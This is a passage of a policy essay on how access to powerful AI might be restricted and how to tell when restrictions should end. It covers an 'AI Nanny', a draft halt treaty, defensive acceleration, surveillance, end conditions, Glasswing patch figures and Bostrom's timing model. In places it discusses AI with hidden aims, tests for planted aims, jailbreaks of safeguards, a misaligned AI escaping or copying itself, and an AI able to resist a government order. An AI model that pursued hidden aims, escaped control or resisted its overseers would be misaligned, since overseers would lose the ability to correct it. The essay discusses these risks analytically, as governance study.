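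### An AI as guardian

An AI could also contain the danger by itself for a long time. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, explored this idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of many robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, while trying to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

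Goertzel wanted his proposed "AI Nanny" to have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The Nanny would prevent catastrophic misuse and stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. It would also make it hard for a human ruler to seize power, unless that ruler had built it or found a way to command it. The outcome would then depend on the Nanny's own alignment. An inhibition against changing its goals would also preserve any mistake in them. Goertzel tried to allow for this by having the Nanny listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions, but the Nanny would decide who counted as thoughtful.

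A pivotal act requires an AI to behave well for one task, whereas Goertzel's guardian would have to do so for up to two centuries. To have a 90% chance of lasting 200 years without a catastrophic failure, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.05% or less. Developers who could build an AI that reliable would already have solved most of the alignment problem and might not need a guardian.

People could have broad access to other AI systems while the Nanny watched over them, so the wait for access might be short. But people would lose this protection if the Nanny failed, and the handover to its more intelligent successor would also be dangerous.

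### An international halt

A reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability. The less a group can persuade governments, the more it needs from its AI, and a group that can persuade nobody needs an AI that can do almost everything. An international halt depends mostly on political ability, and MIRI has moved in this direction, turning its attention to policy in 2023. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two of its researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), compare a halt with three other scenarios and call it the most credible way to avoid human extinction.

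| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to gain control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings come from people who favour a halt, and the halt they rated is one that works. Still, the US project's ratings are strikingly poor. The project would have to turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else, which makes it much like a pivotal act by a government.

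In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that take more than $10^{24}$ arithmetical operations, require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and let anyone carry out smaller ones. The upper limit is low, since the researchers estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train.

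Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs $5\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, all 16 would take about four years to perform $10^{24}$, so a hidden cluster of this size would be of little use for an illegal run.

The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms would gradually undo the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations to train today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in about two weeks. Without the ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict the work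 of the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to make such advances, and check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

Every country would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no other country did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The coalition would sanction countries that refused and could, as a last resort, disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, so they propose starting with smaller measures, such as sharing information.

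Unlike the other ways of delaying access, a halt applies to developers too. The public keeps the AI it already has, and no group gets a stronger system that it could use to seize power. As long as the halt holds, it prevents misaligned superintelligence. It is weaker against misuse because it does nothing about a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues stress that governments have to stop development before such a model exists, but one with dangerous hacking abilities may have appeared in 2026.

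The draft treaty gives the American and Chinese governments considerable power over computing and research. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would end up in control of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty, but it doesn't remove the danger that one of the two governments will restart AI development first. The chips would still exist, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly.

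Ending the halt would not necessarily bring broad access either. Scher and colleagues list strong controls on the spread of AI and a single, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, so another period of restricted access could follow.

Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes setting up the single project from the start. He wrote the proposal for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. A Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only organisation in the world allowed to work on AGI, and a cap of $10^{24}$ operations would apply to everyone else. Its scientists would work in a closed facility on an isolated network, and would develop powerful systems only after they and world leaders had seen strong evidence that this was safe. MAGIC would share the benefits among all countries. It would maintain a "kill switch" for stopping training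 runs and withdrawing models in an emergency, and test it in regular drills.

A shared project could make a long halt more useful, because somebody would be using the best equipment to work on alignment. But it would also gather in one place the knowledge needed to build AGI. A government that left MAGIC could take its scientists home, and they would know more than anyone outside the project. Yudkowsky has warned that a global project might turn into one more dangerous competitor.

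### Gradual defence

Another approach is to make the world harder to harm without restricting AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called this "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He prefers those that work without a central authority, because the authority might itself become a threat.

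*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues, also considers laws and institutions. It distinguishes between avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it and remedying the damage. In the case of an attack on a hospital's computers, the threat of prosecution may deter some attackers, secure software may stop others, and backups let the hospital recover from attacks that succeed.

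Early defence can greatly reduce the harm from an engineered disease. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for anything that is becoming more common, even if nobody has seen it before. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found three weeks earlier is less than a hundredth of the size. Measures that block infection can also be combined. If each infected person passes the disease to three others, air filters that halve transmission reduce this to 1.5, and the disease still spreads. If masks halve it again, to 0.75, the outbreak dies out even without a vaccine.

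Software developers can sometimes prove that a program is free of whole classes of flaws, which is better than looking for them one at a time. In formal verification, they state exactly what the program must do and then prove mathematically that the code does it. This is expensive because it takes a great deal of expert labour, but AI might make it much cheaper.

However, a proof about software applies only if its assumptions are true. In the discussion of Critch's pivotal process, Yudkowsky asked whether verified software would withstand attacks such as Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of its chips. A commenter replied that designers can defeat such attacks if they don't let outsiders run programs on the machine, or if they have three computers check one another's results. Keeping out other people's programs could work for a satellite or a power station,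 but most people need computers that can run new programs.

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Scher and colleagues think superintelligent AI could create entirely new kinds of weapons or methods of manipulation, and consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would be catastrophic and too hard to stop. The risk also grows with the number of dangerous technologies. If AI brings ten, and defenders have an independent 90% chance of coping with each, they have only a 35% chance of coping with all ten.

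The real odds may be better, because one defence can work against many threats, as clean air does against most airborne diseases. A society with no defence against a weapon might also keep people from getting the materials to make it. But these measures mostly address misuse. Secure computers would make it harder for a misaligned AI to escape or copy itself, but they would probably not contain one far more intelligent than the people who built them.

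If gradual defence succeeds against misuse, broad access becomes safe, because the defences are designed for attackers who have powerful AI. Gradual defence also doesn't require a controlling group that might seize power. But it relies on thousands of companies, hospitals and governments, many of which have little money for the work and no deadline for finishing it.

### Monitoring everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks how a civilisation could survive if it discovered a weapon that almost anyone could make and defence against it failed. One of his answers is policing that can reliably stop any person or small group before they act. His example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI examines the recordings and alerts a human officer when something looks suspicious. Such policing would end one part of the semi-anarchic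 default condition. Preventing states from destroying one another would also take stronger global government.

Such a system would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose that one person in 100 million would use the weapon, or 80 of the world's eight billion people. If the system had a 99% chance of catching each one, it would still have a 55% chance of missing at least one. And if it wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people a year while looking for those 80.

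The obvious objection to permanent surveillance is that a government able to stop any small group from building a weapon could also stop any small group from organising an opposition. Tyrannies have fallen to conspiracies, popular uprisings and foreign enemies, but a world government with this system might never face any of them. If bad rulers took over such a government, their rule could last indefinitely, which would be the kind of irreversible disaster that delaying access was meant to prevent.

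Bostrom recognised the danger. He argued that the world might need the panopticon to survive some technologies, but he didn't claim that it should build one now. He also considered preparing the system in advance and switching it on if such a technology appeared. This would spare people the surveillance for as long as possible, but anyone who seized power in the meantime would find the system ready for use.

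Monitoring people also does little about misaligned AI, beyond catching those who run forbidden systems. The inspections in MIRI's draft treaty would be a far less intrusive way to catch them, since they concern computer chips and at most tens of thousands of researchers. But the inspections would work only while dangerous AI takes many chips to train.

With mass surveillance in place, a government could let everyone use powerful AI. But the danger would return as soon as the surveillance stopped, so people would have access only as long as they gave up their privacy.

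### How the proposals conflict

Restricting access can make some of these plans more likely to work and others less likely. To carry out a pivotal act or build the AI Nanny, a project needs a long lead and tight control over its best system. But defenders need that system in hospitals, laboratories and software companies, and sharing it with them may help the developer's rivals catch up. If the project keeps the AI to itself and its plan fails, the world will have had less time to prepare its defences.

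Good defences could also prevent a pivotal act. If everyone had software that nobody could hack, a project couldn't break into a reckless competitor's data centre to stop it. Governments that rely on sabotage would have the same problem. Barnett and Scher point out that mutual threats of sabotage work only if AI projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to see into and damage. A programme to secure every computer would keep those governments out too.

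Secret plans for a pivotal act would also make a treaty harder to reach. A government that suspects an American company of preparing to disable foreign AI projects has good reason to hide the chips that the treaty would require it to declare.

A halt and gradual defence are more compatible. The halt stops attackers' tools from improving, while defenders keep using existing AI to repair software and prepare for diseases. But it also stops defenders' tools from improving. Suppose the yearly risk stays at 1% during a halt and the defences take five years to finish. The total risk is then 4.9%. Without a halt, better AI might let defenders finish in three years, but if the yearly risk rose from 1% to 3% and then 9%, the total would be 12.6%. If better AI let them finish within the first year, the total would be 1%. Someone who expects AI to speed up defence that much should oppose the halt, even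 if they consider AI very dangerous.

Buterin has come to think that defence might need such a pause. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he discussed cutting the world's computing power for AI by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep working. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' AI and keep its own running.

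## What would show that the period has ended

Anyone who proposes waiting until the acute risk period is over has to say how people would know it had ended. Otherwise the controlling group can keep extending the restriction indefinitely by pointing to some remaining danger. An end condition is an observable state that would show the period is over. If people agree on one before the restriction begins, they can hold the group to it.

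The group is a poor judge of whether the period has ended because it has a stake in the answer. A company earns money by opening access, while a government that uses the AI for spying gains by keeping it closed. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later it launched Fable 5 and described the new safeguards as robust enough for general release. It had worked on them for months and had some evidence that they worked. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for a reward found no "universal jailbreak", a general technique for getting past the safeguards. But AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic had also set the condition, built the safeguards and decided by itself that they were good enough.

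### Four candidate conditions

Barnett and Scher propose an end condition for AI as a whole. Their international halt would last until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. This standard does not specify what evidence would meet it, and they list what a successful end would look like among the questions for further research.

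The table makes their standard more specific and adds three conditions reconstructed from the premises of the argument for delay.

| Condition | Observable test | How it could mislead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can verify that the AI is aligned | Independent teams examine many models, some of which other people have secretly trained to have hidden aims, and identify nearly all of those | Planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident | Barnett and Scher's "justified confidence" |
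| Defences hold against attackers with full access | Hired attackers use the AI without safeguards against hospitals, power companies and DNA suppliers, and fail | Hired attackers are few, and there are things they won't try | Reconstruction, from the danger of misuse |
| Rivals can't or won't build something more dangerous | Inspectors account for nearly all advanced chips and test rivals' best models | A well-hidden project looks the same as no project, and better algorithms need fewer chips | Reconstruction, from the danger of a race |
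| Institutions can remove the controlling group | A court or legislature orders the group to hand over control, and it obeys | A group may obey in a drill and refuse when it matters | Reconstruction, from the danger of a seizure of power |

Passing the alignment test convincingly would take a lot of work. Suppose the teams search 20 models with planted aims and find the aim in all 20. A method that misses 14% of hidden aims would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with the same confidence, they would need to search about 300 such models without a miss. Researchers could do this with small models, but the large models people worry about cost far more to train.

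In the test of defences, the attackers need a version of the AI without safeguards. Otherwise they are testing the product's safeguards rather than the world's defences. The people who tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards were testing whether the public could reach its dangerous abilities. Their failure was a reason to sell Fable 5, but not evidence that the world could cope with Mythos 5. Some defences also can't be tested as a whole, because a full test of air filters, for example, would mean releasing a contagious virus.

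If rivals fail their test, the period isn't over. But their failure can be a reason to open access sooner, because defenders will need the group's AI before a rival publishes an equally dangerous model.

The same is true if nobody can remove the controlling group. A longer wait would only make the group stronger, so the remedy is to divide its control or to widen access. The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a partial test of this condition. Anthropic, which said it had given the model to hundreds of millions of people, publicly disagreed with the order but complied. So a government can still stop a leading developer, at least one without an AI capable of resisting, but it is less clear who could stop the government.

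### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers usually restrict a model because of what it can do. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that calls for extra safety measures. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, it might cap, in percentage points, how much a system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two.

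Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds. A company that has stated its risk limit in advance can't easily talk itself into accepting more risk later, and it can still change its safety measures as it learns. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce low ones. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

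This advice works better for starting a restriction than for ending one. A model doesn't become less capable over time, so it stays above any fixed capability threshold it has crossed. But the risk it poses can fall as defences improve. Only a risk threshold, or a capability threshold that is raised as defences improve, can show that the period is over.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government will accept an AI that adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A thousand people a year would use the AI to attempt an attack, each attempt would have a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding without defences, and defences stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The AI then adds about 1 percentage point a year, so access stays closed. If defences improve to stop 99.9%, the AI adds only about 0.1 percentage points and access can open. But nobody knows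 how many people would try. If ten thousand would, the government has opened access at ten times the risk it meant to accept.

Other industries can base their limits on better evidence. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can test aircraft parts and study many years of accidents, but there is no such record for catastrophes that end civilisation.

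British nuclear regulators treat a plant as unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a one-in-10,000 risk of death each year, and as broadly acceptable if that risk is below one in a million. Access to AI could also have two limits. The AI would stay closed above the upper limit, open fully below the lower one, and be released in stages in between, so that small changes in the estimated risk wouldn't keep switching access on and off. The nuclear figures would be very strict for AI, since a 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone is ten times the upper limit.

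A society might accept more risk from AI than from a power station because it expected more in return. That is a judgement about values, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make it. They warn about companies that understate risk. A controlling group that wanted to stay in control would instead have an incentive to overstate it, so someone outside the group should check its estimates, whether they are high or low.

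### One end or several

Barnett and Scher's condition covers AI as a whole, but developers in 2026 have opened access one capability at a time. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for defenders and planned a version for selected biology researchers that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones. Someone could likewise declare the period over for hacking while it continued for biology.

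The main advantage is speed, since a single date for everything would have to wait for the slowest defence, which would probably be vaccines.

It is hard to show that the period has ended because nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It reports that they outperformed specialised protein models, although it hadn't trained them for the task. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it blocked most requests about biology and chemistry because it was no longer sure that the narrow set was enough. A declaration that the period has ended for one ability may therefore hold only until the next model.

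Small risks also add up. If ten abilities each add 0.1% of risk a year, which might be acceptable for any one of them, together they add about 1%. Whoever decides about each ability needs to know how much of the total acceptable risk the others already account for.

The risks of misalignment and concentration of power can't be judged one ability at a time, since an AI with hidden aims could pursue them with whatever abilities it had. A sensible arrangement would judge the risk of misuse separately for each ability, but require general evidence about alignment and control of the group before anyone received the whole system.

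### An AI that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has an AI that is very good at finding flaws in software, and promises to open access once programmers have patched the most serious ones. For the promise to be worth much, the patching has to finish within the catch-up lag. If $B$ serious flaws are waiting, people report $r$ more each month and programmers fix $c$, the work takes

$$\frac{B}{c-r}$$

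months. With an invented backlog of 1,200 flaws, 100 new reports a month and 300 fixes, it takes six months, just within a catch-up lag of half a year. With 250 fixes a month it takes eight, and attackers get a comparable model first. If programmers fix fewer flaws than people report, it never finishes.

Project Glasswing provides real figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published those for 2 November.

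| Date | Flaws reported | Known to be patched | Share patched | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The backlog tripled, even though the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled. At about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

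These totals include minor flaws, but the promise concerns serious ones. In May, by Anthropic's estimate, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the company had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. That left 1,282 to fix. Over the next five months, maintainers patched 532 more flaws of all kinds. Even if every one had been serious, about 750 of the serious flaws known in May would still have been open in November. By then, in Lambert's view, anyone could download a model as good as Mythos Preview. So if Anthropic had made this promise, it would probably have missed the deadline.

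It had tied release to its safeguards instead, but it does make disclosure depend on a condition in the outside world. It withholds details of the flaws until users have widely installed the patches.

Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they couldn't keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet. Companies move faster with their own code. In three weeks, customers used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that patching is much harder for operators of critical infrastructure. A water system could take years to meet a condition that software companies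 meet in months.

The patch counts are also open to dispute. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's dashboard shows 629. Only 15 of the 217 had appeared since early September. Both figures come from Anthropic's own records, so tying access to the number of patches would first require a definition of "patched" and an independent count. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that the company was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

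Some of the reported flaws may not matter. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports, rejected 19 and rated six as low in severity. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck had warned that other people would also find flaws that were left unfixed. If that explains the rise in duplicates, the number of patches understates the progress, but attackers could be finding the same flaws too.

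A lack of attacks doesn't prove that the period has ended either. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two of them. It took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated, but attackers may not have had a good enough model yet.

Patching every known flaw in a program also doesn't show that few remain. A better test adapts a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams search the program separately and compare their lists. If each finds 80 serious flaws and 64 are on both lists, the program probably has about $80\times80/64=100$, of which the teams have found 96. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same AI and tend to find the same flaws. For example, if 76 are on both lists, the method gives a total of about 84, all of which the teams have found, even if the true number is 100 and 16 remain. The teams should therefore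 use different AIs, or at least one should work without AI.

### Opening too early and opening too late

Suppose the evidence gives a probability $p$ that the period is over. Opening too early would cause an expected loss $E$, and waiting when the danger has already passed would cause a loss $W$. Opening is then the better choice if

$$p>\frac{E}{E+W}.$$

If opening too early is 99 times as bad as waiting too long, access should open only when the probability is above 99%.

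The form of access matters most here because a developer can withdraw a service but not published weights. If withdrawal would prevent 90% of the loss from opening too early, the required probability that the period has ended falls from 99% to about 91%. The same evidence could therefore justify opening a service and still be too weak to justify publishing the weights.

A service can also produce better evidence. Kembery and Reed suggest that when the evidence is unclear, a developer might first let a group use the model for a sustained period through a closely monitored service. But they warn that withdrawing access can harm users. Once hospitals rely on a system, a developer may hesitate to switch it off because of a suspicion alone.

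Waiting too long loses time and can also lead to lock-in. A controlling group that has the best AI for ten years may gain enough wealth and influence to ignore the condition for ending the restriction. If this danger makes further delay ten times as harmful, the probability required for publishing weights falls from 99% to about 91%. That is a reason to lower the standard of proof as a restriction continues, provided that opening access would weaken the group. If the group has already gained lasting control, publishing the model may come too late to help.

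The way people run the tests can also cause either error. Suppose an unsafe AI has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and a company eager to sell it repeats the test every month. If the results are independent, the AI has a 46% chance of passing at least once within a year. Kembery and Reed want companies to set in advance how strong the evidence must be (the significance level), publish their failures, and require several passes in a row. Conversely, a group eager to keep control can add more tests to make a failure more likely. If a safe world has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one.

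### Who declares the end

A developer knows its system best, but also has the most to gain or lose from the decision about whether the period has ended. Ji asked whether AI companies should set the terms on which other organisations get access to cybersecurity tools. The conflict of interest is worse if the company is the only member of the controlling group, because it would also be declaring when its own special position should end.

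A government has more authority, but it can act without explaining itself. The US order of June 2026 came after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called it a narrow, potential jailbreak and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks after imposing them. Anthropic had commercial reasons to object, and a slower legal process might have left a real danger open for months. Its complaint about clear grounds was still fair, because without a published condition for lifting the restrictions, outsiders couldn't judge how long they should have lasted.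 A government that uses the restricted AI itself is also part of the controlling group, so it has the same conflict of interest as a company.

An international body could represent people who bear the risk but have no vote in the country that holds the AI. The June order's ban on foreign users covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. But if the body needed unanimous agreement, any member with its own private AI could keep everyone else waiting. Majority voting would prevent this, though a powerful country might ignore the result.

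Voters in a referendum could decide how much risk to accept for cheaper medicine or a higher income, but few could judge whether a test for an AI's hidden aims was sound. The group's AI might also be the most persuasive campaigner.

These roles can be divided. Legislators, perhaps after a public vote, would set the acceptable risk before the restriction began. Several scientific teams with full access to the AI would then estimate the actual risk. When the estimates fell below the limit, a body that the controlling group couldn't appoint or dismiss would declare the period over. The teams would disagree, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, so the legislators would have to decide in advance which estimate counts. Using the median would prevent one unusually optimistic or pessimistic team from deciding the outcome.

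### Preventing endless extension

Kembery and Reed want developers to commit to conditions in advance. They suggest that a report on each major decision also state what would have to change for the developer to decide differently. This would make a broken promise easier to see, but the developer would still make the decision, and access would stay closed if the developer did nothing.

With an expiry date, the restriction ends on a set day unless somebody outside the controlling group renews it. But renewal can become routine. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. A legislature could make repeated renewal harder by requiring a larger majority each time, such as half the votes for the first renewal, 60% for the second and two-thirds for the third. The expiry date might also fall at a dangerous moment,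 so it would be safer for access to widen by one step, for instance from approved partners to a public service with safeguards, than for the weights to become public overnight.

The burden of proof could also shift with time. For the first two years, say, anyone who wanted to open access would have to show that doing so was safe. After that, the group controlling the system would have to show that opening access was still dangerous, since it would have had time to collect evidence and the risk of lock-in would have grown. Outsiders would need access to the system from the start, because the early burden would be unfair if the group kept all the evidence to itself. For open weights, the burden should probably never shift completely, because a mistaken release would be permanent no matter when it happened.

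Outside review makes both devices more useful. Before Fable 5 returned, researchers from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's account in the Free Press Journal. This was better than no review, but the reviewers worked for the government that had imposed the ban, and Anthropic reported their verdict. Reviewers who published their own findings would be easier to trust.

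Sometimes a group can't publish its evidence because attackers could use it. In its ledger of software flaws, Anthropic handles this by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the details, for each flaw it still has to keep secret. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the code to check that they haven't changed. A controlling group could do the same with its reasons for each extension and release them when the danger had passed. If it knew that historians and courts would eventually read those reasons, it might be less likely to invent them. But a hash can't show that the document was true, or that the group included the evidence against its own case, so reviewers would still have to examine the AI themselves.

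## What waiting costs, and arrangements short of broad access

People lose something every day that access is restricted, even if the group in control has promised an end date. Patients go without medicines that AI might have found, companies do without a tool they would have paid for, and everyone outside the group needs its permission. Some of these losses stop when access opens, but others may last. Suppose two firms are the same size, and early access lets one grow by 20% a year while the other grows by 5%. After three years the first is almost 50% larger, and giving both firms the same AI from then on won't close the gap.

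### What a delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of waiting in years of life lost by people alive today. He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have about 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching has a chance $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

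$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. That startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and his later models allow for this caution.

A later launch may be safer. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let safety work reduce that chance at a continuous rate $r$. If the yearly death rate is $m_0$ before a launch (1 in 40) and $m_1$ after a successful one (1 in 1,400), the best time to launch is

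$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some waits calculated from it.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

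These waits are probably too short, because people in the model die too fast. A constant risk of 1 in 40 (2.5%) a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but the actual death rate, 170,000 people a day, is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years, compared with eight months in the table. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since today's population would die faster as it aged.

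In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once developers have a finished system to examine, and slows again when they have solved the easier problems. The best plan is then often to wait months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports a short delay during which a developer has the system and the public doesn't, but gives little support to a restriction that lasts for decades.

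Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence, but a controlling group could launch it without letting the public use it. If the group's AI developed cures and everyone received them, most of the deaths in his model would not count against restricting access. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without a full launch. A 50-year wait would then expose them to less risk of death than ten years does now. But Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

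Waiting also harms some people more than others. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. In a footnote, Bostrom worries that the people who influence deployment may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting decades, and that once those decades pass, a new set of healthy people will prefer the same. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that it becomes a real concern if one actor dominates. The strong version of the argument for delay requires such an actor.

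*Optimal timing for superintelligence* angered some readers. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called its accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, although its calculation leaves out nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out separately.

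### Why concern for future generations favours a longer wait

People who give future generations the same weight as the living can accept a much longer delay. They still see ordinary deaths during the wait as a tragedy, but a tiny one compared with losing a future that might last millions of years. For them, the strongest reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

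The earlier rule for when to open access shows the difference. If the same 20% risk falls by 10% a year, and humanity has a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction while it waits, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk of launching is below 1%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, the best wait is about eight years. So even someone who cares greatly about the distant future shouldn't wait long if waiting is itself dangerous.

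Bostrom left this side of the question for later work, though he cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. A controlling group whose members wanted to live to see the benefits might therefore act sooner than would be best for future generations.

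### Lost income and missing uses

The economic loss is harder to estimate. If wide use of AI would add two percentage points a year to growth, a three-year delay would leave incomes about 6% lower at the end. But the controlling group would also be using its AI and selling some of what it made, so the loss would be only what other users would have added.

Those users might add a great deal, because they know things the developer doesn't. Kembery and colleagues give the example of languages that AI handles badly. If a developer doesn't let outsiders train its model further, the people who speak those languages lose the most, perhaps with little gain in safety. They also stress that there is hardly any evidence on what each kind of access is worth to different users, so any confident estimate of the loss, including the 6% figure, is suspect.

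### Companies and officials choosing the customers

By June 2026, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic had just extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, could now lose business because an AI company had turned down their application. Axios noted that selective access also benefits developers commercially, because they can sell a powerful model while keeping its hacking skills from criminals.

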